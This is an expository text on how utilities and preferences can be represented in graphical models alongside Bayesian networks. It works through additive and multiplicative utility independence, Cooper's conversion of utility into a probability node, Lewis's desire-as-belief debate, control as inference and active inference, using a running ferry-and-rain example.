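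Bacchus and Grove handle such cases with *generalised additive independence*, in which the groups of variables may overlap. The host's preferences depend only on the probabilities for each pair. With three friends, the host is indifferent between two lotteries, each with four equally likely outcomes. In the first, either nobody comes or one of the three pairs does. In the second, either all three friends come or only one does. Any given pair comes with probability 1/4 in both, and both have an expected utility of 0.75. A utility function has generalised additive independence exactly when it is a sum of terms, one for each group, but Bacchus and Grove doubt that anyone could discover such an independence by asking about it directly. In *UCP-Networks*, Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman represent such sums with a directed graph whose arrows show conditional dependence.

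### How an exchange can destroy the sum

Doubling the traveller's utilities on wet days has the same effect on her choices as doubling her odds of rain, but her utility can then no longer be written as a sum of separate terms for the rain and the ferry. Before the change, a cancellation lowered her utility by 8 whenever she had chosen the ferry. Now it lowers it by 16 on a wet day and 8 on a dry one. Her graph therefore gains a link between the rain and the ferry, and these two form one clique with the decision.

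The expected utility of the ferry now depends on the probability that it runs on a wet day:

0.261 × 16 + 0.519 × 8 = 8.33.

If we double the second traveller's utilities in the same way, she values the ferry at 0.320 × 16 + 0.460 × 8 = 8.80. Both travellers previously valued it at 6.24, but they now disagree because the correlation that only one of them believes in affects the ferry's value.

The new link also makes the calculation harder. Programs often compute probabilities from a Bayesian network by grouping its variables into overlapping clusters and keeping a joint table for each cluster. The traveller's clusters are {front, rain} and {front, ferry}. Bacchus and Grove point out that if every term of the utility function fits inside a cluster, a program can calculate expected utility with almost no extra computation. Her original terms fit, but the new term for rain and ferry does not,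 so the program needs a cluster of all three variables. This cluster's table is still small, but a table doubles in size with each true-or-false variable added to its cluster.

Some exchanges preserve the sum. The exchange that replaced the worse forecast multiplied utilities by a factor that depended only on the front. The rain term then depends on the front and the rain, and the cancellation term on the front and the ferry, so both still fit inside the existing clusters. An exchange that concerned the rain alone, rather than the front that causes both rain and cancellations, would need a larger cluster here.

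### A chain rule for utility

The undirected graph has no counterpart to a Bayesian network's parents and conditional tables. In 2009, Ronen Brafman and Yagil Engel proposed definitions of marginal and conditional utility to fill this gap. They choose a reference value for each variable. In the simplest version of the idea, we give utility 0 to the outcome in which every variable has its reference value. The marginal utility of X is its utility when all the other variables have their reference values, and its conditional utility is what it adds once Y has a given value:

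u(X | Y) = u(X, Y) − u(Y).

In the first health and wealth example, the reference outcome is to have neither. Health is worth 2 alone and 5 − 1 = 4 given wealth. Wealth is worth 1 alone and 5 − 2 = 3 given health. The chain rule becomes a sum, 5 = 1 + 4 = 2 + 3, and so does Bayes' rule:

u(health | wealth) = u(wealth | health) + u(health) − u(wealth) = 3 + 2 − 1 = 4.

These are the usual rules of probability with addition in place of multiplication and subtraction in place of division. X is independent of Y if the amount X adds to utility does not depend on Y. Health is not independent of wealth here, since it adds either 2 or 4 depending on wealth.

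With a dry walk while the ferry runs as the reference, the traveller's utility function looks like this.

| Decision | Utility of the decision | Added by rain | Added by a cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0 | −8 | 0 |
| Ferry | −2 | 0 | −8 |
| Stay | −4.5 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the relevant entries, and then 10 to return to her old scale, gives all her utilities. For example, a cancelled ferry is worth 10 − 2 − 8 = 0. The directed graph has one arrow from the decision to the rain and one to the ferry. It has the same shape as her belief network, with the decision in place of the front, but its arrows do not mean that her decision causes rain.

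*Decomposed Utility Functions and Graphical Models for Reasoning about Preferences* (Brafman and Engel, 2010) shows that this independence has the same properties as probabilistic independence. Both obey the semi-graphoid axioms of Pearl and Azaria Paz. One requires that if X is independent of Y, then Y is independent of X. Another requires that a variable independent of two others jointly is independent of each of them. Methods for probabilities that rely only on such properties therefore also work for utilities. Belief propagation, for example, computes probabilities by passing messages between neighbouring nodes, and Brafman and Engel adapt it to utilities with the same formal guarantees.

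The numbers depend on the reference values. If being rich and ill were the reference outcome, health alone would be worth 4 instead of 2. Whether two variables are independent can also depend on the reference values. After we double the traveller's utilities on wet days, rain and cancellation are still independent if walking is the reference decision, because a walker does not care about the ferry. They become dependent given that she takes the ferry, just as fire and tampering became dependent once we learned about the alarm.

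### Utilities that sum to one

In *A Symmetric View of Utilities and Probabilities* (1997), Yoav Shoham proposed *utility distributions* to give utilities the full structure of probabilities. A utility distribution divides an agent's satisfaction into factors, each of which an outcome either provides or does not. Each factor has a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights sum to 1, as probabilities do. The utility of an outcome is the total weight of the factors it provides. If health and wealth are the only factors, and health adds twice as much utility as wealth, their weights are 2/3 and 1/3.

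We can describe the traveller's outcomes with three factors, worth 8, 5.5 and 2 on her old scale. A dry walk provides the factors worth 8 and 2, a wet walk provides only the one worth 2, and a ferry that runs provides only the one worth 8. Staying provides the one worth 5.5, and a cancelled ferry provides none of the three. Dividing each value by the total of 15.5 gives weights of 0.52, 0.35 and 0.13.

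A *bi-distribution* combines a probability distribution over states with a utility distribution over factors and links each state to the factors it provides. We can find the expected utility of walking by summing over factors instead of states. The traveller gets the factor worth 2 for certain and the factor worth 8 with probability 0.59, so walking has expected utility 2 + 0.59 × 8 = 6.72.

Shoham proves that any set of states with a probability distribution and a utility function fits inside some bi-distribution. He bounds the number of factors between roughly the logarithm of the number of states and roughly the number of states itself. The lower bound is logarithmic because k factors have at most 2ᵏ different totals. The traveller has five different utilities, so she needs at least three factors, and three are enough because 8 + 2 = 10. If a crossing were worth 9, no three factors would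 give the right totals, and she would need a fourth. In the worst case, every state needs its own factor, and the utility distribution is no more compact than a list of the states' utilities.

The factors need not correspond to anything the agent would recognise. A dry walk and a crossing share a factor worth 8 only because of the arithmetic. Shoham said he did not know whether factors would turn out to be intuitive, and suggested reasoning instead about sets of factors, such as "having money". The symmetry between probability and utility is also limited, because we can divide the world into elements whose probabilities add or elements whose utilities add, but in general not into elements for which both add. Pairing every state with every factor gives elements for which both add, but the pairs rarely mean anything.

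In a second paper, *Conditional Utility, Utility Independence, and Utility Networks* (1997), Shoham defines conditional utility by the same formula as conditional probability. His example is someone who cares only about owning three cars: a Rolls-Royce with weight 0.1, a Maserati with 0.2 and a Ford with 0.7. If we learn that this person gets no pleasure from British cars, which is a fact about the person's tastes rather than about the world, the Ford's share rises to 0.7/0.9 = 0.78. Shoham distinguishes this from the usual sense of conditional utility, such as the utility of beef for John given that he started with salmon mousse. The new sense covers the utility of beef for John given that he is a vegetarian.

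Utility distributions obey the laws of probability, so the mathematics of Bayesian networks applies to them directly. In these *utility networks*, the nodes are sets of factors and the arrows run from ends to means. For example, a love of art gives value to visiting a museum and to owning a painting, and the wish to own the painting gives value to money. The arrows represent the person's desires, not whether they will visit the museum. On this interpretation, purpose plays the role that causation plays in a network of beliefs, but Shoham offers only small illustrations of it.

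### One graph for beliefs and utilities

Expected utility may not be simple to calculate even when the belief network and the utility function are both compact, as the doubled utilities on wet days showed. In *Expected Utility Networks*, Piero La Mura and Shoham (1999) suspected that the difficulty came from combining sums of utilities with products of probabilities, so they made utilities multiply as well.

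Their definition requires positive utilities and a reference value for each variable. X is independent of Y if changing X from its reference value to another value, with everything else fixed, multiplies utility by a factor that does not depend on Y. Suppose having neither health nor wealth is worth 1, wealth alone 2, health alone 3 and both 6. Health triples utility for rich and poor alike, so the two are independent. If both together were worth 4, health would triple a poor person's utility but only double a rich person's. The two would then be dependent in this sense, although additively independent.

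An *expected utility network* is an undirected graph with two kinds of link, one for dependence in probability and one for dependence in utility. La Mura and Shoham prove that a single graph can display both kinds of independence exactly, with the same restriction as before that the groups X, Y and Z contain all the variables. They define the utility of an event as the expected utility given that the event happens. If Z separates X from Y along both kinds of link, then

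u(X, Y | Z) = u(X | Z) × u(Y | Z),

where each conditional utility is a ratio, such as u(X | Z) = u(X, Z) / u(Z).

Different people can therefore make the decisions about X and Y. Suppose a doctor controls the probability of health, h, and an accountant controls the probability of wealth, k, and the two events are independent. With the utilities 1, 2, 3 and 6, expected utility is (1 + 2h) × (1 + k). Since both factors are positive, the doctor should make h as large as possible whatever the accountant does. If health and wealth were correlated, the product would no longer give the expected utility. An additive utility function would allow the same division of labour even with a correlation, provided each decision affected only its own variable.

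Separation along the utility links alone is not enough. If exercise has no value in itself but improves health, there may be no utility link between them, yet the value of exercise depends entirely on its effect on health. La Mura and Shoham call a variable like exercise purely instrumental.

The multiplicative form suits exchanges better than the additive one, because an exchange multiplies utilities by probability ratios. Adding 1 to all the traveller's utilities makes them positive. A ferry that runs is then worth 9 times as much as a cancelled one, and this remains true on both wet and dry days after we double her utilities in the rain. Her utility function can therefore still be written as a product, although the same exchange meant it could no longer be written as a sum.

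But multiplicative independence depends on the arbitrary zero of the utility scale. The values 1, 2, 3 and 6 are Bacchus and Grove's original values of 0, 1, 2 and 5 with 1 added to each, so they represent the same preferences. Health and wealth are independent only if the constant we add is 1. La Mura and Shoham think it is easy to get people to say how many times better one outcome is than another. On the standard theory, however, preferences between lotteries can't determine these ratios, so their method needs some other way to set the zero.

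### Directed expected utility networks

In *Directed expected utility networks* (2016), Manuele Leonelli and Jim Smith wrote that they knew of only one earlier attempt to put both kinds of dependence in one graph, by La Mura and Shoham. Leonelli and Smith criticised its non-standard notion of conditional utility and its lack of a fast way to compute expected utility. They wanted to help local authorities compare policies on food poverty. An initial study had assumed an additive utility function, but discussions about the authorities' preferences showed that this was far from ideal.

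They built their networks on *utility independence*, a weaker condition than additive independence. X is utility independent of the other variables if the agent's preferences between lotteries on X are the same whatever fixed values the others have. To express this in numbers, Leonelli and Smith choose a better and a worse reference value for X and measure its other values on a scale between them:

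u(x | rest) = (u(x, rest) − u(worse, rest)) / (u(better, rest) − u(worse, rest)).

Any added constant cancels in the subtractions and any change of unit cancels in the division, so the result does not depend on the utility scale. Adding a middle level of health to Bacchus and Grove's example shows the difference from additive independence.

| | Ill | Fair health | Good health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0 | 1 | 2 |
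| Rich | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Fair health is halfway between illness and good health in both rows, so health is utility independent of wealth. But good health adds 2 for a poor person and 4 for a rich one, so the utility function is not a sum of a health term and a wealth term. *CUI Networks* (Engel and Wellman, 2008) uses conditional utility independence to build a graphical model of utility alone.

A *directed expected utility network* has solid arrows that form a Bayesian network and dashed arrows for utility. If there is no dashed arrow from wealth to health, the scaled utility of health does not depend on wealth, given everything else. All arrows must follow a single ordering of the variables, so they cannot form a cycle. The algorithm for computing expected utility starts from the last variable, averages its scaled utilities for each value of its parents, and passes the results back to the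 variable before it.

Suppose the agent has a 0.4 chance of being rich, and health averages 0.8 on its scale if the agent is rich and 0.5 if poor. We eliminate health first. A rich agent expects 1 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.2, and a poor one expects 0.5 × 2 = 1. Then we average over wealth:

0.4 × 4.2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.28.

In a larger network, this procedure passes some results through unrelated variables. Leonelli and Smith's second algorithm avoids this by working with clusters of variables. It requires a link between any two parents of the same variable (the condition Spiegler called perfect) and a directed path of solid arrows wherever there is a dashed arrow. Any of their networks can meet these requirements if we add solid arrows, but each new arrow enlarges a probability table.

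The weaker assumption requires more numbers. The utility function generally has one term for every combination of better and worse reference values, or 2ⁿ terms for n variables. Thirty variables give about a billion terms, unless further independencies reduce the number. The ban on cycles also excludes agents for whom each of two variables changes the scaled utility of the other.

The traveller's problem does not fit the definition directly. Leonelli and Smith assume that the better reference value of each variable is strictly better under every decision, but a traveller who walks doesn't care whether the ferry runs, so the denominator for the ferry is zero. They also allow a different network for each decision, so the utility function for walking might avoid this problem by leaving out the ferry.

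### No zero, no total and no updating

Probability has a natural zero, which belongs to impossible events. The probabilities of N worlds must also sum to 1, which leaves N − 1 free numbers. A utility function over the same worlds has N − 2 free numbers because its zero and unit are both arbitrary.

The difference matters most when we want to ignore a variable. To find the traveller's probability of rain, we add up the probabilities of the four worlds with rain. Adding up her utilities in those worlds would be meaningless, because the sum would depend on where we put the zero of her scale. Brafman and Engel avoid the problem by holding the ignored variable at a reference value. La Mura and Shoham average over it, which makes the utility of an event depend on the agent's beliefs as well as her tastes.

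Evidence also affects the two differently. Seeing rain changes the traveller's beliefs, and with them the expected utility of the ferry, but a ferry that runs is still worth 8 to her and a cancelled one 0. La Mura and Shoham do have a version of Bayes' rule for the utilities of events, but it contains probabilities:

u(F | E) = u(E and F) / (P(F | E) × u(E and F) + P(not F | E) × u(E and not F)).

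New evidence changes these utilities only by changing the probabilities of the worlds within each event. The utility of a complete world stays fixed.

Shoham's conditional utility changes with evidence about someone's tastes. He had in mind cases where a program has to work out what others want, such as when it plans meals for a user or bargains with other agents. Someone who plans John's dinner and is unsure whether he is a vegetarian could also represent this uncertainty with an ordinary Bayesian network, by adding John's diet as a variable and letting the utility of beef depend on it.

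## Can utility be written as a probability inside the network?

A utility function can be written as a probability table in a Bayesian network without changing the agent's choices. Cooper (1988), in *A Method for Using Belief Networks as Influence Diagrams*, worked out a conversion so that programs written for Bayesian networks could also solve decision problems. Some conversions used by other writers do change the agent's choices.

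### Cooper's conversion

Cooper replaces the utility node with a variable G that is true or false. Let k₁ be the agent's highest utility minus its lowest, and let k₂ be the lowest utility with its sign reversed. The table for G is

P(G | a, w) = (u(a, w) + k₂) / k₁.

The best outcome makes G certain and the worst makes it impossible. The traveller's utilities run from 0 to 10, so we divide each by 10 to get the probability of G given that outcome.

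| Outcome | Utility | Probability of G |
|---|---|---|
| Dry walk | 10 | 1 |
| Ferry runs | 8 | 0.8 |
| Staying | 5.5 | 0.55 |
| Wet walk | 2 | 0.2 |
| Ferry cancelled | 0 | 0 |

The decision also becomes an ordinary variable. Cooper deletes the arrows into it and keeps a separate list of what the agent will know when it decides. He gives each option an arbitrary prior probability between 0 and 1, which doesn't affect the result because the program always sets the decision to one of the options before it calculates anything. With no arrows into the decision, conditioning on an option gives the same result as intervening to set it.

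To prove that the conversion preserves the agent's choice, we solve the formula above for u and put the result into the definition of expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(w | a) × (k₁ × P(G | a, w) − k₂) = k₁ × P(G | a) − k₂.

The second step follows because the probabilities of the worlds sum to 1. Since k₁ is positive, the action that makes G most probable also has the highest expected utility. For the traveller, G has probability 0.672 if she walks, 0.624 if she takes the ferry and 0.55 if she stays. If the worse forecast raises her probability of a front to 0.6, the probabilities of G become 0.504, 0.528 and 0.55, so she stays, as she did before the conversion.

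We can interpret G using the lotteries that measure utility, in which the traveller gets either the dry walk or the cancelled ferry. Suppose she exchanged each outcome for the lottery she finds equally good. Then G would mean that she wins the dry walk, and P(G | a) would be her overall chance of winning it if she chose a.

In Cooper's example, the value of two actions depends on a hidden variable, and the agent sees only an indirect sign of it. The utilities run from −3 to 7, so k₁ is 10 and k₂ is 3. After the agent sees the sign, G has a probability of 0.51 under the first action and 0.38 under the second. The expected utility of the first action is therefore 10 × 0.51 − 3 = 2.1, which matches the direct calculation.

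A problem with several decisions, or with something to learn before a decision, takes more than one such probability. If the traveller can find out about the front before she chooses, we first find her best option for each answer and then average:

0.3 × 0.55 + 0.7 × 0.84 = 0.753.

This corresponds to the earlier expected utility of 7.53. Cooper's general formula also alternates between taking a maximum at each decision and averaging over what the agent learns next. The network supplies the probabilities, but its tables don't contain the instruction to compare them and pick the largest, so the program has to do that.

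Writing utility as a probability lets any algorithm for Bayesian networks help with decisions. Exact calculation can take too long in a large, densely connected network, such as one that describes how a disease produces a symptom. Some algorithms instead calculate upper and lower bounds on a probability and gradually tighten them. A doctor using one could stop as soon as the lower bound for one treatment exceeded the upper bounds for all the others. Others estimate each probability by random sampling. Cooper notes that these work well unless the observed evidence is very improbable or there are many pieces of it.

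### Desire as belief

The idea of turning a utility into a probability resembles a philosophical thesis that David Lewis tried to refute in *Desire as belief* (1988). Lewis defended the view, associated with David Hume, that we act to serve our desires according to our beliefs, and that without desires nothing would move us to do one thing rather than another. An opponent might say that believing something to be good is enough to make a rational person desire it.

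Lewis stated the opposing view in terms of Jeffrey's desirability, which we can scale to lie between 0 and 1. For every proposition A there is another proposition, Å, which we can read as "A is good". The desire-as-belief thesis holds that any rational agent satisfies

V(A) = P(Å).

Å is the same proposition for all agents, and the equation must continue to hold when an agent receives new evidence. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, explain Lewis's two arguments against the thesis. In the 1988 argument, Lewis considers an agent that becomes more or less confident of something without becoming certain. As its confidence changes, P(Å) follows a straight line but V(A) follows the ratio of two straight lines, so in general the two come apart. The second argument, from 1996, is simpler:

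1. Suppose the agent learns that A is true. If the thesis still holds, the desirability of A is now P(Å | A).
2. Lewis assumes that learning A does not change how desirable A is. Its desirability was therefore P(Å | A) all along.
3. The thesis also equates its original desirability with P(Å). So P(Å | A) = P(Å), which makes A and Å independent.
4. Ordinary evidence can destroy this independence, and the thesis then fails.

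For example, let A be "tomorrow is dry", with probability 0.59, and suppose the traveller gives Å a probability of 0.5 whether or not it is dry. A friend tells her that at least one of A and Å is true. This rules out the case in which both are false, which had probability 0.41 × 0.5 = 0.205. Her probability for Å rises to 0.5/0.795 = 0.63, but her probability for Å given a dry day is still 0.5. The desirability of a dry day would have to equal both numbers. Pacuit (2011), in the lecture slides *Rationality*, instead uses the evidence that A and Å are not both true. If the friend said this, P(Å | A) would fall to 0 but P(Å) would only fall to 0.29.

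The argument leaves the conditional equation from its second step standing:

V(A) = P(Å | A).

Cooper's node has this conditional form. The rescaled expected utility of an action is P(G | a), the probability of G given the action. The unconditional P(G) could not rank the actions, because it is a single number, 0.615 for a traveller who considers her three actions equally likely. The 1988 argument does not apply to the conditional form either, because P(G | a) is a ratio, P(G and a) / P(a), and can change with evidence in the same way as desirability.

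But G cannot serve as a belief about what is good, because such a belief should be open to evidence and the agent must not receive evidence about G. Suppose someone tells the traveller, "Either you won't take the ferry, or G is true." This rules out every case in which she takes the ferry and G is false, so P(G | ferry) becomes 1 and the ferry looks like her best option. Taking the ferry would be the right choice if she really had a lottery ticket, but she has only a ferry that may not run. Cooper avoids this problem by allowing evidence only about the other variables.

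### Replies to Lewis

Hájek and Pettit accept Lewis's arguments but point out that they depend on keeping Å fixed. If the meaning of "good" depends on the speaker's state of mind, a change in the agent's beliefs can change which proposition Å is. The probability of the traveller's old Å would still rise to 0.63 after the friend's remark, but it would no longer have to match her desire.

Lewis had considered this possibility and thought it made the thesis too easy to satisfy. For each desirability, we would only have to find some proposition with the same probability, and nothing would entitle us to read that proposition as "A is objectively good". Hájek and Pettit reply that several established theories of ethics specify the proposition. According to one, "this is good" means that the speaker approves of it. According to another, the right action is the one that does the most good by the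 agent's own estimate of the consequences. A familiar objection to the first theory is that it implies two people who disagree about what is good don't really contradict each other. Hájek and Pettit answer that people who assume their minds work alike still have something to discuss, since a difference in approval suggests that at least one of them has formed their attitude badly.

Stefánsson and Bradley (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, reject Lewis's assumption that learning A leaves A's desirability unchanged. In the standard version of Jeffrey's theory, desirability measures how welcome a piece of news would be. A proposition the agent is already certain of is no news, so its desirability is fixed, usually at 0. As the agent becomes more confident of A, A's desirability must approach that value. Someone who is almost sure they will survive the day would not be excited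 to hear it. Lewis's assumption therefore conflicts with the theory in which he states his argument.

This reply depends on keeping fixed the desirability of a proposition that is certain to be true. Cooper's conversion instead fixes the scale by the best and worst outcomes, and the assumption holds on that scale. Learning that she will walk changes the traveller's unconditional probability for G but not her probability for G given that she walks.

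Stefánsson and Bradley also object to the thesis without relying on Lewis's assumption. In an example from *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, a 2015 draft of the paper, two friends, Ann and Bob, fall off a boat. We are almost certain that it would be good to save Ann, so the thesis implies that saving her is almost as desirable as anything can be. But saving both seems about twice as desirable as saving one, and no probability can be twice a number close to 1. A lower probability that saving Ann is good would allow the doubling, but it would be absurd to be less sure of this than of a coin landing heads. Cooper's node can represent the example by giving G a probability of 0.5 if we save one friend and 1 if we save both, because these numbers do not measure how sure we are that a rescue is good.

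The natural fix is to allow degrees of goodness. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposed that a rational person desires something to the degree of its *expected* goodness, and argued that this is consistent with decision theory and acceptable to both sides. Stefánsson and Bradley agree that it is consistent, provided that the propositions about value do not have fixed contents. Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, proves that Broome's thesis and three further conditions, which he considers reasonable, can hold together only in trivial cases. Other philosophers hoped to escape Lewis's result by replacing Jeffrey's theory with causal decision theory. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, argues that versions of the result return under most formulations of that theory, and that the one formulation that avoids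 them has other faults.

### Exponentials of reward

Researchers in machine learning have their own way of writing utility as a probability, called control as inference. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, reviews it. An agent takes a series of actions, and each action in a given state earns a reward r. Levine adds a true-or-false "optimality" variable O for every step, with

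P(O | state, action) = exp(r).

The probability cannot exceed 1, so this requires rewards of zero or less, but we can always subtract the largest reward from all of them. To find out what to do, the agent assumes that O is true at every step and infers which actions it probably took. A whole sequence of states and actions then has a probability proportional to

P(sequence) × exp(total reward).

The exponential lets the model divide a long problem into steps. The network multiplies the probabilities of the optimality variables, and a product of exponentials is the exponential of a sum, so the rewards add up. Cooper's linear conversion does not have this property, so he needs a single node for the total utility.

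If the result of every action is certain, the sequence with the highest total reward is also the most probable one, but when results are uncertain, the exponential gives very good outcomes far too much weight. Suppose the traveller knows that a storm front is coming, so rain has probability 0.9 and cancellation 0.5. We can leave her utilities unchanged, since subtracting 10 from each would divide all the exponentials by the same number.

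| Action | Expected utility | Average exponential |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 2.8 | 0.1 × e¹⁰ + 0.9 × e² ≈ 2209 |
| Ferry | 4 | 0.5 × e⁸ + 0.5 × e⁰ ≈ 1491 |
| Stay | 5.5 | e⁵·⁵ ≈ 245 |

Staying has the highest expected utility and walking the lowest, but the order is reversed for the exponentials. If the three actions are equally probable beforehand, assuming that O is true raises the probability of walking to 0.56 and lowers that of staying to 0.06. Almost all of the 2209 comes from the one day in ten without rain.

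Cooper's conversion gives the right answer here, with G having a probability of 0.28 for walking, 0.4 for the ferry and 0.55 for staying. The answer is the same if we assume that G is true and infer the action, because with equal priors walking gets 0.23, the ferry 0.33 and staying 0.45. The change in ranking therefore comes from the exponential, which curves upwards and so replaces the traveller's utility function with that of someone who loves risk.

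It also makes her choice depend on the unit of utility, which is arbitrary in the standard theory. If we divide all the traveller's utilities by 10 before taking exponentials, the averages become 1.37 for walking, 1.61 for the ferry and 1.73 for staying, and she stays, because the exponential is close to a straight line over such a small range.

Levine attributes the risk-seeking to conditioning on success, which changes the agent's beliefs about the results of its actions as well as about the actions themselves. Given that the traveller walks and that O is true, the probability of a dry day rises from 0.1 to 0.997, so she plans as if she had some control over the weather.

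### Fixing the world and changing only the policy

Levine's remedy is to forbid this change of belief. The agent looks for a policy, meaning a probability for each action in each state, but keeps the original probabilities for everything it does not control. Among all the distributions it can produce in this way, it picks the one closest to the distribution that conditioning on success would give. The distance between a distribution q and a distribution p is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

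Σ q(x) × log(q(x) / p(x)),

which is zero only if the two are the same. Finding the closest member of a restricted family is called variational inference. Here the tables for the world cancel, and the agent has to maximise

expected reward + entropy of the policy.

Entropy measures how unpredictable a distribution is, and is zero if one option is certain. For a single decision, the solution gives each action a probability proportional to exp(EU(a)). It takes the exponential *after* averaging over the weather, so an unlikely dry day no longer dominates. If the front is certain, the traveller stays with probability 0.775, takes the ferry with probability 0.173 and walks with probability 0.052.

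The ranking is now correct, but she still chooses at random, and her expected utility is 5.10 instead of the 5.5 she would get by always staying. She maximises expected utility plus entropy, and this policy's entropy of 0.65 brings its total to 5.75, compared with 5.5 for always staying. Levine describes an adjustable "temperature" that divides the rewards. At a temperature of 0.1, the traveller would choose something other than staying in fewer than one in a million decisions. As the temperature approaches zero, the policy approaches ordinary maximisation of expected reward.

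Levine admits that the remedy is somewhat unsatisfying, because the agent no longer simply conditions on success in a graphical model. To get sensible choices, the method has to treat the agent's actions differently from the other variables, as an influence diagram does.

### Preferences as prior beliefs

Active inference, a theory of perception and action from neuroscience, describes an agent as acting to avoid surprising observations. It represents what the agent wants by a probability distribution over states or observations, called its prior preferences. The agent assigns high probability to the observations it wants and acts to bring them about. A common choice is to make the preferred probability of an outcome proportional to the exponential of its reward. If we use the traveller's utilities as rewards, her prior preferences assign probability 0.87 to a dry walk, 0.12 to a ferry that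 runs and 0.01 to staying. The other two outcomes have a combined probability below 0.001.

Kuhn (2025), in *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, sets out the quantity that such an agent minimises, its *expected free energy*. If the agent can observe the state directly, this is the divergence between the outcomes it expects from an action and the outcomes it prefers. With preferences proportional to exponentials of utility, minimising it is the same as maximising

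expected utility + entropy of the outcomes.

Levine's remedy also adds an entropy, that of the agent's own choice. Here the agent instead favours actions whose results are hard to predict. Suppose the traveller has heard the worse forecast, which gives a front a probability of 0.6, and that the outcomes are the five in Cooper's table above.

| Action | Expected utility | Entropy of the outcomes | Sum |
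|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 5.04 | 0.66 | 5.70 |
| Ferry | 5.28 | 0.64 | 5.92 |
| Stay | 5.5 | 0 | 5.50 |

The traveller used to stay after this forecast, but now she takes the ferry. She would stay again if all her utilities were four times as large, so here too her choice depends on the arbitrary unit of utility. It also depends on how we describe outcomes. If each outcome included the weather and the state of the ferry whatever she did, the entropy would be the same for all three actions, and she would stay.

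When the agent cannot observe the state directly, expected free energy contains a different second term. The agent maximises the average logarithm of the preferred probabilities of its observations, plus the amount it expects to learn about the hidden state. Defenders see this as an advantage because one quantity covers both getting what the agent wants and exploring. *Active Inference* (2026) considers the theory as a way to study agency in AI systems, and claims that it includes expected utility maximisation and also explains exploration.

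*Active Inference* also denies that the theory merges desire with belief. The agent's beliefs are its probabilities for hidden states and model parameters, and its desires are separate prior preferences over observations. Because the agent always minimises expected free energy, any unexpected behaviour must come from its beliefs, its preferences or its model. An observer who sees only the behaviour has the usual difficulty of telling which is responsible.

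*On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* (2025) makes the separation less strict by letting agents have preferences about their own beliefs. The agent balances the utility of holding a new belief against its divergence from the old one. In the simplest case, suppose the traveller's utility rises in proportion to her confidence in a dry day, and is 1 unit higher when she is certain of a dry day than when she is certain of a wet one. The best balance multiplies her odds of a dry day by e, or about 2.72. Her preference alone therefore raises her probability from 0.59 to 0.80, without any new evidence.

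Kuhn disputes the claim that active inference includes expected utility theory as a special case. One argument for that claim uses a T-shaped maze with a reward in one arm and a penalty of equal size in the other. The agent has two moves, cannot leave an arm once it has entered, and can use its first move to look at a cue that reveals where the reward is. Defenders of active inference wrote that an agent maximising expected utility would not care about the cue. Kuhn replies that the agent would care if it compared whole plans. Guessing has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, and looking first has an expected utility of 1, so the ordinary value of information is enough to explain why the agent looks.

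In a second version of the maze, the agent can leave the wrong arm. Guessing now earns a total of 2 or 0 with equal probability, and looking first earns 1 for certain. An agent that maximizes expected utility prefers to look first if it has diminishing marginal utility for reward. For example, if its utility is the square root of the reward, guessing has an expected utility of 0.71 and looking first has a utility of 1. Defenders counted the agent's indifference between the two options against expected utility, but that indifference comes from assuming that utility equals reward.

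In Kuhn's example, a paraglider must choose between two mountains. The first is 1 kilometre high, and the paraglider reaches the top with probability 0.6. The second is 1.5 kilometres high, and the probability of reaching the top is 0.4. Failure is worth nothing. Both choices have an expected height of 0.6 kilometres and the same entropy, so an active inference agent whose preferences are exponentials of height is indifferent. A cautious agent whose utility is the square root of height prefers the first mountain, which has an expected utility of 0.6, compared with 0.49 for the second.

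A defender could put the square root of the height into the exponential, and the agent would then prefer the first mountain too. Kuhn accepts that this would work, but doubts that it fits a theory that is supposed to derive behaviour from physics rather than from each agent's tastes. The examples therefore count against a version of active inference in which reward alone determines the preferences.

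Kuhn also finds a model in economics that closely resembles active inference. In this model, an agent maximises expected utility minus a penalty for deliberating, which is again measured by a divergence. We can derive a distribution of preferred outcomes from the agent's solution, and Kuhn assumes that this distribution is the same for every action. Under that assumption, an agent that can observe the state minimises the same divergence as an active inference agent with those preferences. If the agent cannot observe the state, its objective contains an additional entropy term, which favours less predictable observations.

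### When the goal is no longer a separate part

Jern and Kemp, in *Capturing mental state reasoning with influence diagrams* (2011), asked whether people represent other people's decisions with something like an influence diagram. Any influence diagram can be turned into a plain Bayesian network if we also replace the decision with a table of what the agent does. In Jern and Kemp's example, Alice sees the colour of a rolled die and earns a reward for naming it. In the plain network, her decision table has her naming red when the die is red and blue when it is blue. If the game changes to reward her for naming the other colour, an influence diagram with the new utilities predicts that she will switch. The plain network still predicts that she will match the die, because changing its utility table doesn't change its decision table.

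Cooper's conversion avoids this problem because it never stores the agent's choice in a table. If the traveller came to value a crossing at 9, we would change one entry for G from 0.8 to 0.9, and a new calculation would favour the ferry. If her choice to walk were stored in a table, someone would have to know her new choice before they could update the table.

To test their idea, Jern and Kemp used a game in which a machine shows two different shapes, chosen at random from three, in Boxes 1 and 2. A player chooses a shape for Box 3 and earns points if it differs from the other two. Before choosing, the player covers the machine with a card that hides both boxes, only Box 1, or neither. Fifteen undergraduates saw records of ten rounds by another player and inferred what the player knew by rating, after each round, how likely the player was to have used each card.

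If the player always makes the best choice, even a single success is informative. A player who sees both boxes always picks a different shape, one who sees only Box 2 does so half the time, and one who sees neither does so a third of the time. After one success, Bayes' rule gives these three possibilities probabilities of 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18. After ten successes in a row, the probability that the player sees both boxes is 0.999. That probability drops to zero if the player ever matches Box 1.

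In a second experiment with 17 participants, including the original 15, the player could see everything, but a card applied at the end of each round determined which boxes counted for points. Participants now had to infer what the player valued. Jern and Kemp compared the ratings in both experiments with the predictions of four models.

| Model | Correlation, what the player knew | Correlation, what the player valued |
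|---|---|---|
| Influence diagram, best choice | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Influence diagram, choices in proportion to expected utility | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Logic alone, without probabilities | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Plain Bayesian network | 0.86 | 0 |

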